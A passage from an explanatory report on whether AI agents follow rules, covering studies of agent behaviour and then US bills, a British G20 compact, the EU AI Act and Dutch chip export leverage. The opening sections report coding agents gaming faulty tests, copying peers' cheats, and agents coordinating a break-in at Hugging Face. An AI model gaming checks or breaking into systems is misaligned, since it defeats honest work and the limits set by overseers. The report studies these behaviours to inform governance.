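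In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same OpenAI model in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of members' earlier submissions. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid added this sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

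Agents were far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated.

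Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

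Warnings worked much less well when the record showed that an earlier cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the record omitted whether the cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid thinks agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. The record may also have shown agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, which would help explain why many copied rejected cheats.

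The results varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that better training can make agents follow a rule under peer pressure, though 84 trials cannot show that the model never fails. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

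The experiments tested an instruction about programming rather than a law, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The findings are still a warning for law-following AI, because an agent that obeys the law when tested alone may stop once it sees other agents break it successfully.

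Agents have also broken rules together outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organization METR, found that OpenAI agents had coordinated a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The bills before the US Congress

Today's rules on AI bind developers, users and states, and no country's law yet treats an AI system as able to commit an offence itself. In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, members of Congress have proposed several stricter laws for developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

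| Bill | What it would require or allow |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including use by the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would carry out the checks |
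| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations would evaluate advanced models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what O'Keefe and colleagues want, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company could not avoid liability by saying it never told its agent to break the law. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of development. Hashim says its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

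The FRONTIER Act, as the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, which Obernolte has not formally backed, would leave stronger state laws in place.

A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

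None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January will have to start again. Companies can refuse voluntary commitments, and in September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow (ARI 2026). If a bill became law, American companies could challenge it in court but could not opt out. Congress or the president could still reject the bills, however, and a later Congress could repeal any that became law. A Chinese developer with no business in the United States would be largely beyond the reach of such a law.

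### What other states could do

A country without leading AI companies cannot pass a law that governs how an American or Chinese company trains its models at home. To influence that training, it has to persuade the American or Chinese government or control something the companies need.

Britain is trying persuasion. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

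- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The compact would have little of what Abbott and colleagues call legalization, because its aims are broad and the G20 has no court and cannot make binding law. The United States or China could therefore refuse to join, or could agree and then do nothing. Britain is an unusual advocate for countries without leading AI companies, because Google DeepMind is based in London, though its American parent company controls it. Britain can offer expertise through its AI Security Institute, which will propose international standards and is ready to help other countries with safety.

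At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made a similar proposal for a global compact based on human oversight, safety by design, transparency and strict limits on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (Outlook India, *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*). Donald Trump boycotted the summit, and his administration had already rejected centralized international control of AI (Deccan Herald, *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*). The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), produced when the United States chaired the group, opens instead with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

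The European Union has more leverage because it controls access to a large market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on that market to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, wherever they are based. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company can avoid these duties by staying out of Europe, but it would lose many customers. The act gives the EU much less power over a model that an American company uses only in its own offices in California. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, so enforcing the act could start a trade dispute.

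The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print the most advanced computer chips, and the Dutch government decides whether it may export them. As with Iceland in NATO, a small country controls something a great power badly wants. So far the Dutch have used this power mainly against China, largely because the United States urged them to. Using it against the United States would be much harder, because ASML's machines depend on American parts, including a light source developed in California, and the United States could cut off the supply.
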